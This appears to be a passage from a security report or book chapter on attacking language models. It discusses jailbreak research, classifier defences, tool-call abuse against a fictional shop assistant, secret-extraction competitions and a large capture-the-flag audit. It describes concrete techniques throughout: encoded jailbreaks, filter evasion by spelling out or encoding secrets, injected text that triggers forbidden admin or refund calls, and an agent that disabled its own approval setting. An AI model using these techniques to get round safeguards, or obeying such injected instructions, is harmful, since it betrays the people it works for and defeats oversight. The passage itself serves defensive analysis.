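HackAPrompt players had to make a model say "I have been PWNED", which no provider forbids, so the competition tested whether they could override a developer's task and hardly tested safety training. Schulhoff and colleagues argue that someone who can force an arbitrary phrase may also be able to force toxic text. That is less certain for a model with strong safety training, which would resist the toxic text but not the phrase. To illustrate attacks on safety training, researchers can use a mild request that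 models still refuse. The running example in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) is a question about which tools would cut down a stop sign.

### Judging a reply

Wei and colleagues read about 5,500 model replies themselves and labeled each as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They did not grade the answers for quality, so a wrong or useless answer still counted as a successful attack.

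Larger tests need an automated judge. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics for this. Suppose a harmless challenge forbids a model from explaining how to fold a paper boat. An unrestricted model first answers the question several times, and software turns the recurring details into a checklist of, say, 12 points. A second model then marks answers against the checklist. If the unrestricted answers cover eight points on average, an attack succeeds when its answer covers at least four.

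This catches empty answers, but attackers can exploit the checklist. Some of Sharma and colleagues' testers reworded a harmful question until it was nearly harmless, and others elicited very long replies that earned points through their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful entries had mainly exploited the grading rather than the defence.

Automated judges also disagree with people, sometimes by a wide margin. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) includes a blind human audit of 500 replies. People considered only 14% of the replies harmful among those from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, that a judge called Granite had marked as jailbreaks. They considered 79% harmful among those marked by the judge from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark. The choice of judge alone could make the measured attack success rate for that model several times too high. *JailMeter* (2026) sets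 a stricter standard and counts a reply only if it gives concrete and complete content that matches the original request.

### Why safety training fails

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations, which have become the standard ones. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that makes the first two objectives conflict with the third. One type of attack imposes style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. This worked on GPT-4 for 25% of 32 harmful requests. It worked for none when the researchers inverted the rules to encourage apologies and caveats, which shows that the content of the rules mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

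The second explanation is mismatched generalisation, in which a model learns to read far more kinds of text than its safety training covers, including codes, rare languages and odd file formats. When Wei and colleagues wrote the requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and asked for encoded replies, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, but 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not read the question.

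Combining attacks can make a request less like anything in the safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) sets out to test mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that models resist individually. In Wei and colleagues' earlier tests on Claude v1.3, asking for an agreeable opening never worked, restricting the style of refusals worked for 16% of requests, and Base64 worked for 38%. The three combined worked for 66%. Separately, they could have covered at most 54% of requests, so the combination must have succeeded on some requests that resisted all three.

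Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models would not solve either problem, because scaling does not remove the conflict between objectives and safety training must cover every new skill a model gains. Later evidence is mixed. *JailMeter* tried 11 published attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models, and success rates were generally lower for newer models, so training does help against known attacks. But some small models resisted better than large ones because they could not follow complicated attack instructions, just as GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read Base64.

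In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much jailbreaks reduce the quality of a model's answers. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. These results fit the prediction that attacks become more useful as models improve, but the test did not measure how often safety training prevented the models from answering.

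Mismatched generalisation is the better supported of the two explanations because it predicts which models an attack will fail on and why. The competing objectives explanation is harder for outsiders to check because it concerns training that providers do not fully disclose.

### Classifiers around the model

Because safety training may always have gaps, a provider can add a filter that only detects harmful content. Wei and colleagues warned that a filter weaker than the model it guards would miss anything it could not read. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to make such filters work, initially against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

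Sharma and colleagues began with a constitution, a plain-English list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model with no safety training wrote example requests and replies for both kinds. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and adding known types of jailbreak. They also had another model invent new attacks, and mixed in ordinary harmless text. They then trained one classifier to check the user's input and another to rescore the reply after every token and stop it once the score passes a threshold.

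The researchers invited 405 people to test a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of the 113 reports described a method that got the model to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. One method had appeared to, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply.

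That prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The human testers had attacked the stricter prototype, so their failure is little evidence of how well the later version would resist them. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bounty programme did find one universal jailbreak.

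The two separate classifiers missed some attacks. If a user agrees with Larkfield's assistant to call lighthouses "tall tents", a filter that sees only the reply will mistake a poem about lighthouses for one about camping. Attackers also scattered pieces of a request through harmless material for the model to put back together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced an exchange classifier to catch such attacks by reading the reply alongside the request. This classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, so the paper added a lighter check in front of it. In the final version, this check is a probe that reuses activations the main model already computes. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% to the exchange classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores then determines whether to block the exchange.

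The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for each stage. A serious breach is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| System | Running cost (older system = 100) | Serious breaches found | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
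| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly needs less computing than its predecessors, and Anthropic puts its computing overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The gain in security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious breaches. Testers found one, but chance could explain the difference, and the researchers also changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds. Outside the bounty programme, experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported that an automated attack got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past the deployed classifier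 on three Claude models, with little loss in answer quality.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

Refusals went up again when Anthropic extended its filters to hacking. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reported that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions. Requests that trigger them go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This figure is not directly comparable to the 0.05%, because one session can contain many requests, but users noticed the difference. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, at least for a day. Anthropic reported that the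 later Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards still triggered more often than Opus 5's. It also reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

### From embarrassment to dangerous assistance

If a shop's chatbot writes poetry or swears at somebody, anyone can post a screenshot and embarrass the company that deployed it. But the attacker has gained only text that was available elsewhere.

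The second kind of damage is contractual. In 2023, a customer of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville told its sales chatbot to agree with anything the customer said, and the bot then accepted an offer of $1 for a 2024 Tahoe and called the deal legally binding. The vendor took the bot down, as Zoppi Serpa and colleagues recount. The attack broke a business rule rather than a safety policy. A customer who dictated the bot's answer would probably struggle to convince a court that the offer was genuine. An honest buyer who relied on a wrong answer about a discount would be a bigger risk to the dealership.

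The expensive classifiers are meant to prevent dangerous assistance. In a 2025 espionage campaign that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also list, state-sponsored hackers got Claude Code to help them by claiming it was working for a legitimate security firm. The agent then did 80% to 90% of the work of attacking roughly 30 technology companies, banks and government agencies. The false identity resembles role-play in a CTF, but here it led to attacks on real computers.

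A more recent case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a bypass is dangerous. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

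Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was minor. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it believes the researchers got past them only within that margin. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

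Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far the result exceeds what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks the method works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. The comparison with weaker models is the right test of the first criterion, and the Amazon bypass scores low on it. But Anthropic ran that comparison on its own product while the product was off the market, which is a good reason to have outsiders do the scoring.

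## Finding and triggering hidden tools

A call to `refund_order` would cost Larkfield money, unlike a sonnet about lighthouses, because the shop's software acts on the call before anybody reads it.

### From a definition to an action

A tool is ordinary code, such as a function that sends money back to a customer's card. The developer describes it to the model in a definition. Larkfield's might contain:

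- **Name:** `refund_order`
- **Description:** Refunds an order to the card that paid for it. For staff use, once a parcel is confirmed lost.
- **Inputs:** `order_id` (text), `amount` (number), `reason` ("lost" or "damaged")

A refund goes through the same loop as the assistant's search of customer reviews: the model returns a call, the software runs the matching function, and the result goes back to the model. In the version that OpenAI's *Function calling* describes, the software labels each result with the ID of the call it answers. The call itself is just text in a fixed format:

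`{"name": "refund_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "LK-2093", "amount": 85, "reason": "lost"}}`

The model has no connection of its own to the payment system, so whether any money moves depends on what the software does with this line.

OpenAI's service, like Anthropic's, puts tool definitions in the system message. Even if Larkfield leaves refunds off every customer page, the refund tool's definition is still in the model's context. That definition is also likely to be thorough, because Anthropic advises developers to explain when to use a tool, when not to, and what each input does. An attacker would want to know the same details.

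The reliable way to hide a tool from customers is to leave its definition out of requests made on their behalf. Two OpenAI features offer less protection. The `allowed_tools` setting limits which tools the model can call but leaves the full list in place to save on caching costs, so the model can presumably still describe the others. Tool search, which OpenAI offers to save tokens and improve accuracy, loads some definitions only when the model looks for them, but it doesn't by itself check who the user is.

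### Four steps to a refund

Suppose a customer called Mara has received her €85 tent and wants the money back as well. In the first version of the shop, only a sentence in the system prompt reserves refunds for staff.

Mara first has to discover the tool. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, a training guide from a web-security software company, recommends asking the model which programming interfaces it can use, and adding misleading context if it won't answer. This is the same kind of extraction as asking for the system prompt. The model's answer may include a tool that doesn't exist, but Mara can check by trying to call it, because the call will fail if the tool isn't real.

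She then needs the arguments. Her order number is in her confirmation email, and she can learn from the model that "lost" is an accepted reason.

The third step is to get the model to emit the call. The shop's rule depends on whether Mara works there, which the model cannot verify. If she claims to be from the returns department, the model can only judge how plausible that sounds, and she can try again if it refuses.

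Finally, the backend has to accept the call. It finds the function named `refund_order`, confirms that the amount is a number and the reason is on the list, and runs the function with the shop's payment credentials. The payment company receives a valid request from Larkfield, and Mara gets her €85.

The second version of the shop uses the same prompt and model, and the first three steps go the same way. But before running the function, the server takes Mara's identity from her login session and checks whether her account may issue refunds. Her account lacks that permission, so the server returns an error and the assistant apologises. Mara's manipulation of the model succeeded, but she gained only a description of the shop's tools.

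This works only because the identity comes from the session. If the tool had an input called `is_staff`, the model would fill it in, and Mara could influence it as easily as the amount. OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for anything the software already knows. One of its examples is a refund function with no inputs, where the code supplies the order number. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also removes a value that an attacker could choose.

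### Confused deputies and excessive agency

The assistant in the first shop is a confused deputy, a privileged program that acts for an unprivileged party. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Hardy's example was a compiler with permission to write to a protected directory that held the system's billing records. A user without access to those records could overwrite them by naming the billing file as the compiler's output file.

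*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem using R, the set of all permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for which

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

At Larkfield, Mara does not have permission for refunds, but the assistant does. The second shop checks Mara's permission before it pays, while the first relies only on the assistant's.

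An attacker can still get past a check on the logged-in user's permissions. Suppose a member of staff asks the assistant to summarise some reviews, and one of them contains an instruction to issue a refund. The staff member is allowed to issue refunds, so the call passes the check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that software should consider both whose authority a call uses and the source of the text that prompted it. The source is harder to establish, because the model produces a call from its whole context and does not reliably record which sentence was responsible.

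Excessive agency is the broader design fault of giving a model more power than its job requires. F5's *LLM01 and LLM06*, a security vendor's lab page, attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Larkfield's assistant has all three. Customers have no use for a refund tool, the tool's credentials cover every order, and nobody approves a refund before it is issued. The server check stops Mara, but the assistant still has a tool it doesn't need, and whoever adds another tool may forget the check.

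### Challenges built around privileged tools

*Exploiting LLM APIs with excessive agency*, a PortSwigger lab, follows the same four steps with few obstacles. A shop's chat assistant can call a debugging tool that runs any command on the database. The player asks which tools exist, learns that this one accepts a complete command, and gets the model to delete a user named Carlos. In another PortSwigger lab, an interface the model can call has a conventional bug that lets the player run operating-system commands. A permission check might not prevent this, because a tool that customers are allowed to use can still mishandle its input.

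Lakera's game Agent Breaker adds defences as the player advances. According to Lakera's *Inside Agent Breaker*, the public version has five levels per application. The early levels rely on the system prompt. Later ones add a classifier that checks the purpose of a message, a model that checks for malicious instructions and, at the end, Lakera's own commercial filter.

The game's shopping agent challenge tests only whether players can discover tools and learn their arguments. Executive Offense's *Labs2Learn* walks through the first three levels, with a score of 100 on each. At level 1, a plain request was enough to get the names, descriptions and inputs of three tools, which looked up purchases, sent marketing emails and compared prices. The level 2 agent refused that request but complied when the message included text formatted like an addition to the developer's instructions. At level 3,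 putting the same text inside a real shopping question was enough to get complete schemas. Executive Offense considers schemas a worse leak than names. An attacker who sees an input for a user ID, for example, might try someone else's. The challenge ends before a player can find out whether the backend would return another customer's purchases.

The corporate messaging assistant in the same game tests the third step. The player has to get the model to send all employees an email that appears to come from the chief executive. Bazinska and colleagues score the sender, recipients and body of the tool call separately and average the results. A call with the right sender and recipients and a half-matching body would score (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83, which is enough to pass. The score depends only on the model's tool call, so a win doesn't show whether a real mail server would let an ordinary employee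 send as the chief executive.

In a 2026 contest run by the security company Snyk, the software did execute the model's tool calls. adragos' *Snyk CTF 2026* (2026) explains how the winning team solved the contest's five AI challenges. One of them, Notely, was a notes assistant running on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Its `get_notes` tool accepted any username, and the only safeguard was an instruction in the system prompt to fetch only the current user's notes. Chat messages were limited to ten characters, but usernames could have up to 255, and the software copied them into the system prompt. The winners got around the message limit by registering a username that read like an extra rule, which they then triggered with a nine-character message. This attack would not have worked if `get_notes` had taken no username and the server had used the one from the login session.

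Only the winning team solved Admin Only Forum. An agent summarised private messages to the forum's administrator and had a tool called `make_user_admin`. Its system prompt included instructions never to use that tool and to treat the messages as untrusted. The winners sent a message that imitated a finished summary followed by a new request, which presented the forbidden call as a routine test of the tools. Early versions got the model to describe the call in words, which had no effect because the software acts only on a structured call. The final version took about five to ten attempts. The forum was not accepting new administrators, so its developers could have removed the tool.

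Backstage Pass had a privileged function that was not in any tool definition. Its agent wrote comments on GitHub. Before posting a comment, the surrounding software searched it for words such as "flag" or "password", read any file with that name, and pasted the contents into the comment. A developer who checked every tool call would have missed this, because the model's ordinary text triggered the file read.

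Hidden functions were a problem in web applications long before language models. In one track of AccuKnox's *AI Security CTF*, players inspect a web application's traffic and show that the server still accepts requests the browser hides.

### What b3 measured

To build b3, Bazinska and colleagues replayed Agent Breaker's successful attacks against all seven of the game's models and kept the best seven for each level of each application, 210 in total. They then tested 34 models, some both with and without reasoning, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers. Each application's 21 attacks ran five times at each level, for a total of 3,150 scored responses per configuration. A model's vulnerability score is the average of its response scores, from 0 to 1, and lower is safer. Responses can earn partial credit, so a score of 0.30 does not mean that 30% of attacks succeeded. Inspect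 Evals' *b3* explains that a response at the third level scores zero if the judge flags it.

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was the safest overall and at each level. Turning reasoning on made most models safer, though an earlier competition had pointed the other way. The exceptions were two very small models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Without reasoning, larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family. With reasoning, size helped somewhat, as these scores show:

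| Family, reasoning on | Larger model | Smaller model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.28 | 0.31 (mini) | 0.38 (nano) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.36 (Pro) | 0.50 (Flash) | 0.53 (Flash-Lite) |
| Claude 4 | 0.31 (Opus) | 0.25 (Sonnet) | not tested |
| gpt-oss | 0.44 (120b) | 0.45 (20b) | not tested |

The results on tool calls are more limited than the total of 3,150 responses suggests. Only the messaging assistant tests direct tool invocation, so a model's score for that task type comes from one invented email tool. Two applications test indirect invocation. Rankings were roughly the same for applications with and without tools, although some models stood out on tool use. Because so few tools were tested, a developer choosing a model to handle refunds would have to test it on that task.

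The published b3 scores include no models newer than November 2025. Outsiders who test newer models can't compare their results directly with those scores, because Bazinska and colleagues withheld the strongest attacks from the public dataset. The public attacks averaged a score of 0.18, compared with 0.56 for the 210 attacks in the benchmark.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a more recent benchmark, from July, in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. The figure was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4% and 43.9% for OpenAI's less capable Terra and Luna variants. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, so some test cases must have been much harder than others.

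*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised call. The average rate was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models of the kind companies use for heavy traffic, and 18.9% for 15 flagships. This seems to conflict with b3's finding on size, but the comparison was between groups of models from different developers, which differ in much more than size. Both groups also had outliers, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the averages.

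In Mellafe Zuvic's paired tests, Gemma 3 12B never attempted a forbidden action when a planted instruction crudely demanded it, but attempted the same action 57.1% of the time when the instruction presented it as necessary for the user's task. A developer who tests only with crude attacks could therefore wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

### Tools in deployed products

Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for connecting models to tools, and of the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let a developer choose which tools the model gets, but none checks by default whether a call with particular values is allowed. Stripe's restricted keys limit the kinds of operation an agent can perform, but within those limits the toolkit's public code passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

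To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed it on a simulated payment system. A small program that compared the account with an approved list blocked the same call. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that the frameworks are vulnerable, since they leave this check to the developer. A developer who uses the defaults and adds no checks ends up with an application like the first version of Larkfield.

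The credentials behind a tool determine how much damage a bad call can do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets an application load tools from separate programs called servers, often written by strangers. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories, with a growing share that take actions instead of just reading data. They also cite research showing that MCP servers often run with broad access to the host computer, so a server that needs only one folder may be able to read every folder on it.

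MCP also gives outsiders a way to write into the model's context. The model receives a tool's description along with its definition, so a malicious description can influence the model even if nobody uses the tool. b3's desktop assistant, with its poisoned weather tool, models this attack. The real cases that Bazinska and colleagues list as counterparts include a 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. In it, an agent had access to a user's WhatsApp account and to an unrelated tool from a malicious server. The unrelated tool's description got the agent to send the user's message history to the attacker through the legitimate WhatsApp tool.

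They also list a 2025 vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Copilot's agent could edit files in a programmer's project without approval, including the file with the setting that required approval before it ran commands. Instructions planted in source code or on a web page could get the model to turn off the approval requirement and then run commands on the programmer's computer. The agent was meant to edit files, but nothing outside the model stopped it from editing the one that controlled its own permissions. Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025.

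## Extracting a secret the model has been told to guard

Larkfield's discount code, TENT-4417, is easier to steal than a refund because the code is already in the assistant's context and no server checks a customer's permissions before the assistant writes it in the chat.

In the password game, a type of CTF, the organisers put a secret in the system prompt, tell the model to protect it and often add an output filter. Players see only the chat. They usually win by submitting the secret, so the model's replies can reveal it in any form, and players don't need the rest of the prompt.

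The model in the game has a simpler instruction than the one at the shop, because it must never reveal its secret. Larkfield's assistant has to give the code to customers whose parcel has gone missing, so a dishonest customer may get it without any prompt injection by falsely claiming that a parcel is lost.

The best record of how attackers and defenders play comes from the 2024 competition at the SaTML conference. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. Teams first defended a secret of six random letters and digits, held by either GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-70B, both long obsolete. A defence could have three parts: extra instructions in the system prompt, a short Python program that rewrote replies, and a second model that also rewrote them. Each part was limited to 512 characters, and the organisers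 rejected defences that spoiled the answers to ordinary questions. In the attack phase, teams could practise freely on every defence before trying to extract its final secret in ten guesses.

### Filters and decoys

The simplest output filter blocks any reply that contains the exact secret. At Larkfield, it would block a reply containing "TENT-4417" but miss one that spelled the code out as "T, E, N, T, then four, four, one, seven". The filter only checks for an exact match, and a language model can express the same information in many other ways if an attacker asks it to.

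The SaTML defenders knew this and extended their filters to cover changes of case, missing characters, letter-by-letter spelling and standard encodings such as Base64. Each addition stopped one kind of transformation, and attackers moved on to another. One winning attack team made up a code in which the model repeated a word for each character of the secret, and the number of repetitions showed whether the character was a digit, a lowercase letter or a capital. Defenders could not have anticipated this code in their filters. Attackers also asked for one or two characters at a time. A filter can't block every reply that contains a 4, because prices and delivery dates contain it too.

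Two of the three winning defences instead tried to destroy part of the information by using a Python program to change the capitalisation of the reply. On GPT-3.5, the second model then restored normal capitals, which it could do for English prose but not for a random string. If five of the six characters are letters, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to capitalise them, more than the ten guesses allowed. Attackers got around this by having the model state in words whether each character was a capital.

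A filter can also confirm a guess, because the program behaves differently when a reply contains the secret. The WreckTheLine team's defence, for example, returned the user's own message whenever it found the secret in a reply. If Larkfield had an exact-match filter, a customer could ask the assistant to repeat several possible codes, one per message, and the filter would block only a reply containing the real code. Debenedetti and colleagues report that some teams checked their candidates this way without using up a scored guess.

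All three winning defences also used decoys, fake secrets for the model to reveal in place of the real one. WreckTheLine's prompt contained five, so an attacker who submitted them all would have wasted half of the ten guesses. But the decoys never changed, so attackers noticed that the same strings came back however they phrased the request. They told the model to ignore those strings and continued until they had the real secret. A decoy therefore slows an attacker at first, but very little once the attacker knows its text.

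### How many answers a secret takes

A reply can leak part of a secret without containing any of it. If the assistant says the discount code has no 9 in it, an attacker can rule out every candidate with a 9. The more information a secret contains, the more such answers an attacker needs.

The SaTML secrets used 26 small letters, 26 capitals and ten digits, or 62 symbols in all. The number of possible six-character secrets is

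62⁶ = 56,800,235,584 ≈ 5.7 × 10¹⁰

and the information in one of them, if all are equally likely, is

log₂(62⁶) = 6 × log₂ 62 ≈ 6 × 5.954 ≈ 35.7 bits.

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, so about 36 truthful answers are enough. An attacker can put the 62 symbols in a fixed order and ask whether the first character is among the first 31. Either answer leaves 31 candidates. Further questions reduce these to at most 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, for a total of six questions per character and 36 for the six-character secret. Without any answers, an attacker would need about 28 billion guesses on average.

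An attacker needs fewer answers to extract a code with a predictable format. If the attacker knows that Larkfield's codes consist of TENT and four digits, only 10,000 codes are possible, or 13.3 bits, and 14 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one.

*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives the general rule:

number of queries ≥ H / ℓ

Here H is the number of bits in the secret and ℓ is the average number of bits that each answer leaks. A model that simply states the secret leaks all 35.7 bits at once. A yes-or-no answer leaks at most one bit, and less if it is unreliable. When a model gives the correct answer with probability p, and its errors are random, the most that one answer can reveal is

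1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At p = 0.9 this comes to 0.53 bits, so the attacker needs at least 68 answers instead of 36. At p = 0.5 it is zero, because the answers are no better than random guesses. The calculation is optimistic for the attacker if the model makes the same mistake every time, because repeating the question won't expose the error.

Open-ended replies can reveal more than one bit. *Spore* (2026) describes a method that extracted more than one bit of private data per query from GPT-5.4. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tested how the information visible to an attacker affected the number of queries needed for three kinds of attack, including system prompt extraction, on seven models. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred with the model's probabilities for each token, and a few dozen with its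 full reasoning. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, doubling the leaked information roughly halved the number of queries. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed request didn't follow this pattern, because they didn't use what the replies revealed.

Hiding the reasoning and limiting the number of messages should therefore make extraction slower. A per-account limit helps less if the attacker can open more accounts. Refusing every question about the secret in the same way is better in principle, because identical refusals carry no information, but it is hard to get models to do this consistently. In a challenge called Groc Code at the 2026 Snyk contest, adragos got a model to reveal an administrator's username by having it correct a false claim about the username. The model then quoted the password while explaining that it could not disclose it. Those credentials opened the administrator's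 page, which contained the flag.

### Two early competitions

The SaTML competition had 163 registered teams, 39 of which submitted a total of 72 defences. The organisers accepted 44. In the attack phase, 65 teams held 137,063 chats, of which 5,461, or 4%, led to a correct guess. Thirty of the attacking teams never extracted a secret, yet every defence failed at least once. The low success rate per chat gave the defenders little protection, because attackers faced almost no penalty for failed chats during practice.

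Longer chats succeeded more often, up to a point. The last column of this table gives approximate success rates, calculated from the percentages that Debenedetti and colleagues report.

| Attacker's messages in the chat | Share of successful chats | Share of unsuccessful chats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.8% | 82.5% | 3% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 9.3% | 5% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 4–7 | 12.6% | 4.1% | 11% |
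| More than 7 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 5% |

Several attackers found that a model was more likely to discuss its instructions after a few harmless questions, such as what the capital of France is. But the table can't show how much the extra messages helped, because teams presumably continued only when the first replies looked promising. Some of the single-message successes are also misleading, since a few teams collected a secret over several chats and the records count only the last one.

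Six of the seven best defences ran on Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following the defenders' instructions. One winning team suggested that this was because GPT-3.5, though harder to manipulate, could then encode the secret in complicated ways that passed the filters. In the team's view, Llama-2 was easier to manipulate but usually changed the secret only slightly, so the filters caught it.

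Tensor Trust, the other large attack-and-defence game, drew far more players. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2024) published 563,349 attacks and 118,377 defences from the game in *Tensor Trust*. Each player protected an imaginary bank account by choosing an access code and writing instructions to go before and after whatever a visitor typed. The model had to output "access granted" for the right code, so a player could not win by making it refuse everything.

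An attacker could get into an account by extraction, which meant getting the model to reveal the code and then typing it in, or by hijacking, which meant getting the model to output "access granted" without the code. Protecting a secret is therefore not enough when the model also controls access to what the secret unlocks. If Larkfield's assistant could apply discounts itself, an attacker could similarly hijack it to get a discount without ever learning TENT-4417.

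In tests based on the players' attacks, GPT-4 resisted both extraction and hijacking better than the other models while still accepting correct codes. The Llama 2 chat models were much worse at resisting extraction than hijacking. They tended to write long, helpful refusals that repeated parts of the text they were refusing to reveal. Toyer and colleagues also found that giving the defence and the attack different message roles in GPT-3.5 Turbo made little difference.

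Some attacks from the game also worked on real products. Toyer and colleagues adapted three promising attacks to request a joke about Kim Jong Un, which ChatGPT, Claude and Bard normally refused to tell. They tried ten wordings of the request on each chatbot. One attack reliably produced a joke on all three, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text. With more manual work, the researchers combined material from the game with their own jailbreaks and got Bing Chat and the writing tool Notion AI to give dangerous instructions.

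Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite these results as external validation of password games. The results show that some of the methods work outside the game, but the transferred attacks bypassed content restrictions and did not extract secrets. Toyer and colleagues also looked for real applications on which to test prompt injection. They could usually override the system prompts with little effort, so they did not need the game's more sophisticated attacks.

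### The Nevan audit

Both competitions tested models that few people would now deploy. The largest recent test is Nevan, an audit that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues published in November 2026. It covered 363 models from OpenRouter's catalogue as of October 6. Of these, 296 revealed the flag and 50 did not. The researchers excluded the other 17, which they could not test through text, for example because a model produced only audio or was no longer available. The capture rate was 82% of all the models, or 86% of the testable ones.

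The first technique, a request to translate the instructions into French, captured 116 flags, even though the order to protect the flag specifically ruled out translation. A translator normally leaves a string like a product code unchanged, so the flag came through intact. The models evidently followed the user's description of the job as translation rather than the order.

Many of the newest models from the large American developers were among the 50 that resisted.

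| Developer | Recent models not captured | Examples of captured models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 and 4.7 | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 |

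Newer models did better within each family, with some exceptions. The original GPT-5 kept its flag, for instance, while GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 lost theirs. Claude Haiku 4.5, the safest model in the b3 benchmark, also lost its flag. The two results are compatible because b3 averages a model's responses to a fixed set of attacks, while Nevan needed only one success by an attacker that could keep changing its approach.

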